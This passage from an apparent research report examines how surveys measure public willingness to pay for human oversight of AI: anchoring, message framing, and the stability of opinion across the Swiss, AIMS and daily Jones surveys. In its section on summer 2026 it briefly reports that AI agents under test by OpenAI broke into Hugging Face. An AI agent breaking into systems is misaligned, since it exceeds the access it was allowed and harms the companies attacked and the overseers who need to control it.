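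Many claimants presumably don't know that AI decides some of the claims, so they would answer a question about "keeping" officials as if officials still checked every claim. If researchers correct them first, some may feel they have just lost something, and others may conclude that the AI works well enough because they never noticed it. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents about the 60 claims and compare their valuations with those of the other half.

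Researchers can also avoid setting a starting point by asking people to choose between two new services, as Acquisti and colleagues did with the shoppers who had no card. Many of the choice experiments on medical AI do roughly this by having respondents compare two imaginary clinics. The prices they estimate may therefore lie between what people would pay to gain a clinician's check and what they would demand in return for losing it. However, respondents know that doctors make most medical decisions today, and they may use that as their reference point even if the survey doesn't mention it.

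The order of the options can also affect a neutral choice. Shoppers chose the anonymous card more often when they read about it first (42.2% compared with 26.7%), although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Researchers can randomize the order to address this. For the council, they could then report two prices, one for keeping the 40 checks and one for restoring the 60, instead of a single average that depends on how many claims the AI was handling that year.

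### Which messages prompt people to act

Messages about AI can change how worried people are, which rules they support and what they would give up for those rules, but a message that changes one of these may not change the others. Researchers have mostly tested whether messages raise concern or get people to act in small ways, such as signing a petition.

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, reported a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers scored each harm by how willing people were to act on it. Environmental damage scored highest at 100, followed by job losses (58) and harm to relationships (38). Human extinction scored lowest at 14. The scale appears to be relative, since the top score is exactly 100, so the results do not mean that seven times as many people were willing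 to act on environmental damage as on extinction.

More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Unlike a poll answer, signing is an action, but it takes a minute and costs nothing. The overall share also doesn't show how many people signed because of what they had read. In its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab planned eight groups per country. If the British trial kept that number, each group had about 430 people, and a difference between two groups in the share who signed would have to be about 6 percentage points to be unlikely to arise by chance, so smaller differences in the ranking may be due to chance.

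Anger was the only emotion that predicted whether people acted. But Social Change Lab did not randomly assign people to feel angry, and those who already distrusted AI companies may have been more likely both to get angry and to sign.

Existential risk also came last in a second test, in every demographic group. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper by Trippenbach and colleagues for the Seismic Foundation, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. Jobs were at or near the top in this test but far behind environmental damage in the first. The tests used different messages and measures, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other, but the difference makes it risky to build a campaign on the exact order.

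Neither result means that people place little value on preventing extinction. Most of the people Schubert and colleagues surveyed said that humanity should prevent its own extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people push away thoughts of their own death, and that there is nobody to rescue in a story where everyone dies. Someone who feels powerless also has little reason to sign a petition, however bad the outcome would be.

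In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Hoes and Gilardi found that messages about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about more immediate harms. Together with the two mobilisation tests, this suggests that a message can increase worry about a danger and still be among the least effective at getting people to act on it.

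### Messages for AI and messages against it

Concrete messages may work just as well in favour of AI. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a report by the consultancy Teneo on how to win the argument for AI in Britain, used a randomised survey of 2,004 adults. Promises of shorter waiting times and better frontline care in the National Health Service persuaded people more than dramatic visions of how AI might transform society. This held across age groups and political divides.

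If concrete consequences persuade people on both sides, the wording of a valuation survey could easily favour one side. People choosing between "a lower risk of AI catastrophe" and "three weeks longer for a hip operation" can picture the second much more clearly. With "fewer children harmed by chatbots" and "slower innovation", the first is much easier to picture. The labels in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment may have had this problem mildly. A fair survey would describe what people gain and what they give up in equal detail.

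The weakest evidence about messages comes from reports that combine focus groups with reactions to slogans. *UK Compass*, which draws on focus groups, a survey of 2,774 British adults and real-time tests of five policy messages, concludes that the public overwhelmingly favours more active regulation. One participant, a former teacher, said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." Remarks like this help researchers write questions in words that people use. But focus groups are small, their members influence each other, and an organiser can choose the most striking quotes. Real-time reactions show which lines people like while hearing them, but don't measure what they would pay for.

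There is better evidence, including Kuo and Gallego's experiment on the drawbacks of technology policies, that messages affect support for rules. But neither they nor the message testers asked people to pay or give up a specific amount.

### From a change in support to an amount of money

Even an accurate measure of how a message changes support doesn't show how much it changes WTP. Take the wetlands exercise by Whitehead and colleagues, in which half of respondents say yes at a cost of $20 and each extra dollar lowers the programme's score by 0.14. Suppose a message raises the share of yes answers at $20 from 50% to 60%. In the logit model, this adds 0.405 to the score (the natural logarithm of 0.6 / 0.4), so the typical respondent's WTP rises by

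0.405 / 0.14 = $2.90.

If people cared less about the cost, so that each dollar lowered the score by only 0.014, the same ten-point rise would be worth $29. A message tester who doesn't vary the cost can't tell these cases apart.

Researchers could measure the effect in money by randomly assigning people to read a message about jobs, a message about extinction or no message, and then asking them to vote on an AI safety programme at different yearly costs. Every group would have to vote on the same programme, which would lower the same risks. Otherwise, people who read about jobs might think they were paying to protect jobs, and the researchers would be comparing the values of two different goods.

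Extinction messages might do better in this test than they did in the mobilisation tests. People taking a valuation survey learn what the programme would do and how much it would lower the risk, whereas people asked to sign a petition are left to wonder whether their signature will achieve anything. A believable programme could help if people don't act on extinction because they feel powerless, but if they don't believe that AI could kill everyone, they will vote no even at a low cost.

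## Whether these preferences last

A safety law or a hospital's contract for AI software can last for years, so anyone who relies on a survey when deciding on one needs to know whether people would still give the same answers later. The effect of a message about AI on those answers may wear off within weeks.

### Three kinds of stability

Preferences can be stable in three ways. The same person can give the same answer twice, the average across a population can stay the same, or people can keep ranking the options in the same order after a major event. Any of these can be true without the others.

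Suppose researchers ask 100 customers in spring, and again in autumn, whether they would pay $5 a month for an AI agent that asks before it spends money. These numbers are invented:

| | Yes in autumn | No in autumn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in spring | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No in spring | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Of the 100 customers, 50 said yes the first time and 50 said yes the second, so a pollster who interviewed a new sample each season would report no change. But 40 of the 100 changed their answer, compared with about 50 if they had all answered by tossing a coin.

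People may also keep ranking safeguards in the same order when the amounts they would pay change. If willingness to pay (WTP) for the approval step fell from $10 to $4, and WTP for a label on AI-written messages fell from $5 to $2, customers would still value approval twice as much as the label. A regulator could use the ranking to choose between the two safeguards, but not to decide how much either may cost.

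### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

The Swiss study *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much human control people wanted before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It surveyed 1,514 adults in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. Both groups picked what they thought was the best way to make each of seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, stopping a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. The table shows the average across all seven.

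| Who should decide | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% | −1.2 |
| AI, with a human who checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% | −3.9 |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% | −1.5 |
| A human, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% | +7.5 |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% | −0.9 |

Only the second and fourth rows changed by a statistically significant amount. Support rose for the option that keeps AI out altogether and fell for the option in which a human oversees an AI's decision, although Baumann and colleagues describe the result as increased demand for human oversight. The combined share for the two options in which a human decides, with or without AI advice, rose from 60% to 66%.

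The two waves evidently covered different people. The researchers collected answers anonymously, set quotas for age, gender and language region in both waves, and compared the results with a test for separate samples. The study therefore measures whether the overall results were stable, not whether individuals kept the same answers. If the same people had taken part twice, the totals in the table would be consistent with anywhere from 7.5% to 100% of answers changing.

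The ranking of the decisions was more stable than the averages. In both waves, acceptance of AI was lowest for releasing prisoners, stopping therapy and hiring, and much higher for detecting fake news and setting insurance premiums. The ranking of the four ways to decide was less stable. A human with AI advice stayed first and AI alone stayed last, but the gap between the middle two shrank from 12 points in 2022 to almost nothing in 2023.

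The reason opinion changed is less clear. News coverage of AI in Switzerland tripled over the period, and Baumann and colleagues suspect that stories about chatbots' errors and biases made people more sceptical. They had no comparison group that missed the news, so they can report only that the change coincided with the boom. University graduates' acceptance of AI stayed fairly steady, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell in five of the seven scenarios, and men's fell in only one.

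None of the options had a price or an error rate, so the study shows a change in what people prefer, but not in what they would give up to get it. With only two measurements, nobody can tell whether the shift will last or only reflects a temporary drop in AI's reputation that summer.

### American opinion, by the year and by the day

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, ran its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) call the survey longitudinal in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, but they excluded earlier participants from the 2023 wave, so the survey, like the Swiss study, follows a population rather than individuals.

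The arrival of ChatGPT made little difference to the average answers on most questions. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared 93 results from 2021 and 2023 and found that only nine had changed significantly. One of these changes was that people felt more threatened by AI. The questions were the same in both years, except for how respondents entered two forecasts.

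Support for banning the development of sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences of its own, rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023. That rise was not statistically significant after a correction for the large number of comparisons. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports 66% support in the survey's third wave, which makes the rise look more like a real trend. However, respondents did not have to give anything up for the ban, and it concerns a technology that may not exist.

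A far more frequent measurement comes from *Support for AI Development* by Jones (2026), a sociologist at Stony Brook University (not the Stanford economist of the same surname). An automated system has surveyed 11 new American adults every day since 18 April 2024, asking how much they agree with the sentence "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a scale from −3 to +3. Support averaged 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30 days of the published data, which end on 31 May 2026.

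Jones gives each of these averages a margin of error of about 0.05, which looks too small for about 330 people. The spread of answers implied by his comparison of men and women suggests a margin closer to 0.18. Even with that larger margin, the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The two averages also don't show a rise in between. Jones fitted two straight lines to the data and found that support grew by about 0.41 points a year until April 2025, then fell by about 0.98 points a year. On those slopes, it was back at its starting level by September 2025. Researchers who surveyed people only in April 2024 and September 2025 would therefore have concluded that opinion was stable. Jones calls this analysis speculative, and the lines explain only about a quarter of the day-to-day variation. Much of the rest is probably noise from samples of 11.

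Jones also ran a weekly survey from 2020 to 2022, but its question was worded differently, so its results can't extend the later series. In April 2022, support averaged 4.48 on a scale from 1 to 7, equivalent to 0.48 on the newer scale. The apparent doubling of support by 2024 could reflect the change in wording. The old question asked how much people opposed or supported AI development, while the new one asks how much they agree with a supportive statement, and some people agree with statements regardless of their content.

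### Caution, party and the choice of sample

Respondents to the daily survey also rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Each extra point is associated with 0.20 points more support for AI development, so support is about two points higher among people at the top of the risk scale than among those at the bottom. This gap is nearly four times the fall in average support over the two years.

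If willingness to take risks is a lasting trait, people's views on AI may depend partly on something the news doesn't change. This trait can't be the whole explanation, because average support fell. Jones surveys each person only once, so he can't show whether a cautious person who opposes AI today will still oppose it next year. The link between willingness to take risks and support for AI may have strengthened slightly over time, but that could be chance.

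Other differences were less durable. Republicans' average support for AI development exceeded Democrats' from December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and Congress. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful technology more when their own party holds power. If so, a change of government could shift the answers even if AI stayed the same. Support also fell faster among younger people than among older people.

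Jones recruits through Prolific, an online platform where people take surveys for pay, and its members are not typical Americans. In the 2024 AIMS survey, Pauketat and colleagues asked the same questions of 1,510 people from Prolific and 1,099 from a nationally representative sample. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the items. Prolific members saw less risk in AI, and 57% of them supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 66% of the representative sample. They were also more likely to have talked with an AI (64% compared with 29%), but demographics and experience with AI did not reliably explain the differences in their answers.

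The daily survey may therefore overstate the level of support. Its trend could still be right if Prolific members change their minds at the same time and in the same way as everyone else. That is plausible for news that everyone hears, but less so for something like job losses in online work, which would affect people on Prolific first.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some of their training. To measure whether these events changed public opinion, researchers need surveys that asked the same question shortly before and shortly after them. Searches found no published series that clearly did this.

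The polls from that autumn measured opinion after the events. In the AP-NORC survey reported by the Los Angeles Times, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was too slow. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Without an earlier reading, neither figure can show whether opinion changed.

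YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a survey from 18 to 21 September. The increase in its title is evidence about the summer only if concern began rising then, and in the daily survey, support for AI development had already been falling for more than a year before the break-in.

Comparing different polls does not reliably show whether these preferences last. Slightly more people agreed with an off switch in the AI Policy Institute's June survey than called human control highly important in the AP-NORC poll. This difference does not show that the break-in made Americans care less about control, because the two polls used different types of question and covered different populations.

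The polls are more useful for checking differences between groups. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older, and about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Both results fit the pattern in the daily survey.

The daily survey could answer the question about the summer, because it ran throughout with the same wording and Jones plans to continue it until at least June 2027. Before the events, he also forecast average support of 0.01 in December 2026, assuming the existing trend would continue.

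The analysis would have to allow for that trend. At 0.98 points a year, support would fall by about 0.25 points between the three months before July and the three months after, even if nothing had happened. With roughly 1,000 respondents in each period, support would have to fall by at least another 0.15 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Even a drop that large might have other causes, such as the midterm election campaign, in which data centres had become an issue. Support might also recover by the following spring.

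Even a lasting drop in support wouldn't show that people would pay more for safety. They might simply trust AI companies less and expect a safety programme run with those companies to achieve less.

### Asking the same person twice

The surveys so far don't show whether individuals' preferences stay the same over time. Researchers check this with a test-retest study, in which the same people answer the same questions again after a few weeks or months. There seems to be no such study for choice experiments on AI features or for what people would pay for those features. Researchers have not yet published even a first direct valuation of lower catastrophic risk.

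The evidence therefore has to come from studies of other goods, and it supports the stability of average values more strongly than that of individual answers. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1997), in *Temporal Reliability of Estimates from Contingent Valuation*, asked Americans to value a programme to prevent another oil spill like that of the Exxon Valdez in Alaska. A new sample answered the same questions about two years later, and the estimated willingness to pay was not significantly different. Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, had the same people in Germany repeat a choice experiment about wind turbines and found only moderate reliability.

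How well these results apply to AI is uncertain. Oil spills and wind turbines did not change much between the two surveys, but an AI system can improve considerably in two years. Many people had also seen an oil spill on the news or a wind turbine from the road, while few have seen a doctor overrule an AI.

A retest would also show what an average from a choice experiment means. In the invented example of two clinics that differ only in oversight and price, the model predicted that about 60% of people would choose the clinic with oversight if it cost $10 more. Perhaps 60 in every 100 people would always choose it and the other 40 never would. Or perhaps everyone wavers, and each person has a 60% chance of choosing it on any given day. Both populations produce the same share. In the first, everyone repeats their choice in a retest. In the second, the chance that a person makes the same choice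 twice is

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

A clinic serving the first population could offer two services and expect patients to stay with the one they picked, but in the second population, about half of the patients would choose differently the next time.

The timing of a retest is awkward. After a week, people may remember their answers and repeat them to seem consistent. After a year, they may have changed their minds for good reasons. A third interview helps to separate careless answers from real change. If answers are equally reliable each time, and any later change depends only on what people thought at the second interview, then

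reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃,

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second answers, and so on. In an invented case, the correlations between neighbouring interviews are 0.6 and the correlation between the first and the third is 0.45. The reliability is then 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.45 = 0.8. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8 gives 0.75, the correlation between people's underlying views at neighbouring interviews. A researcher with only the first two interviews would see 0.6 and think those views less stable than they are.

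Retests would be especially informative about never-switchers, who refuse AI judges or weapons at every improvement offered. Someone who refuses a 100% improvement in May but accepts a 5% improvement in September was probably not following a moral rule. In the surveys that Marginal Revolution described, most opponents of AI said that nothing would change their minds, and retests could check that claim too.

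### Settled values or answers made up on the spot

Many psychologists think people rarely have a price already worked out for something like human oversight, and instead come up with one when a researcher asks, from whatever the question brings to mind. That would explain why the shoppers near Pittsburgh valued anonymity so differently depending on which gift card they started with, and why Swedes offered almost the same amount for a small cut in accident risk as for a much larger one.

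This view should apply well to AI, since few people have had to pay for human oversight. The Existential Risk Observatory found that few Americans think of AI unprompted as a likely cause of human extinction. People who have not thought about a risk are unlikely to have decided what they would pay to reduce it.

Those who believe that people express settled values can argue that prices made up on the spot should not keep producing similar results. The Swiss ranked the seven decisions in much the same order before and after the AI boom, although the second sample was made up of different people. In a 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, 69.1% supported pausing AI development, and 65.9% did when the question was framed the opposite way. The framing should have made more difference if people had invented their opinion while reading. People who priced lottery tickets for Chapman and colleagues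 were also fairly consistent when selling both tickets or buying both.

These replies are weaker evidence than they seem. The Swiss ranking and the support for a pause show that people have fairly settled views about where they want AI and how fast it should develop, but people can hold such views without having settled prices. The lottery prices were consistent only within one sitting, and for tickets whose odds and prizes people could read. The steady average WTP in the oil spill surveys could come from people who make up a price each time, as long as the same questionnaire leads them to make it up in the same way.

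The most plausible account combines the two views. People come to the survey already wanting certain things, such as a human involved in decisions about prisoners, and with a rough sense of which decisions matter most. They settle on an amount while answering, and it depends on the starting point and the sums they are shown. A repeat survey is therefore likely to find again that people want more human control over prisoner release than over fake news. The estimate that a human check is worth A$79 a visit is less reliable, even if a repeat survey with the same range of fees gives the same number.

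However, a changed answer was not necessarily made up, because the person's beliefs about the risk may have changed. Suppose a man would pay $10 a year for each percentage point by which a programme lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe. He first thinks it would lower the risk by one point, so he offers $10. After reading about the break-in at Hugging Face, he thinks it would lower the risk by three points, so he offers $30. His offer has tripled, but he values safety the same. Researchers who repeat a valuation after an incident should also ask how much respondents now think the programme would lower the risk. If a respondent's offer rises while his beliefs stay the same, either his values have changed or he never had a settled price.
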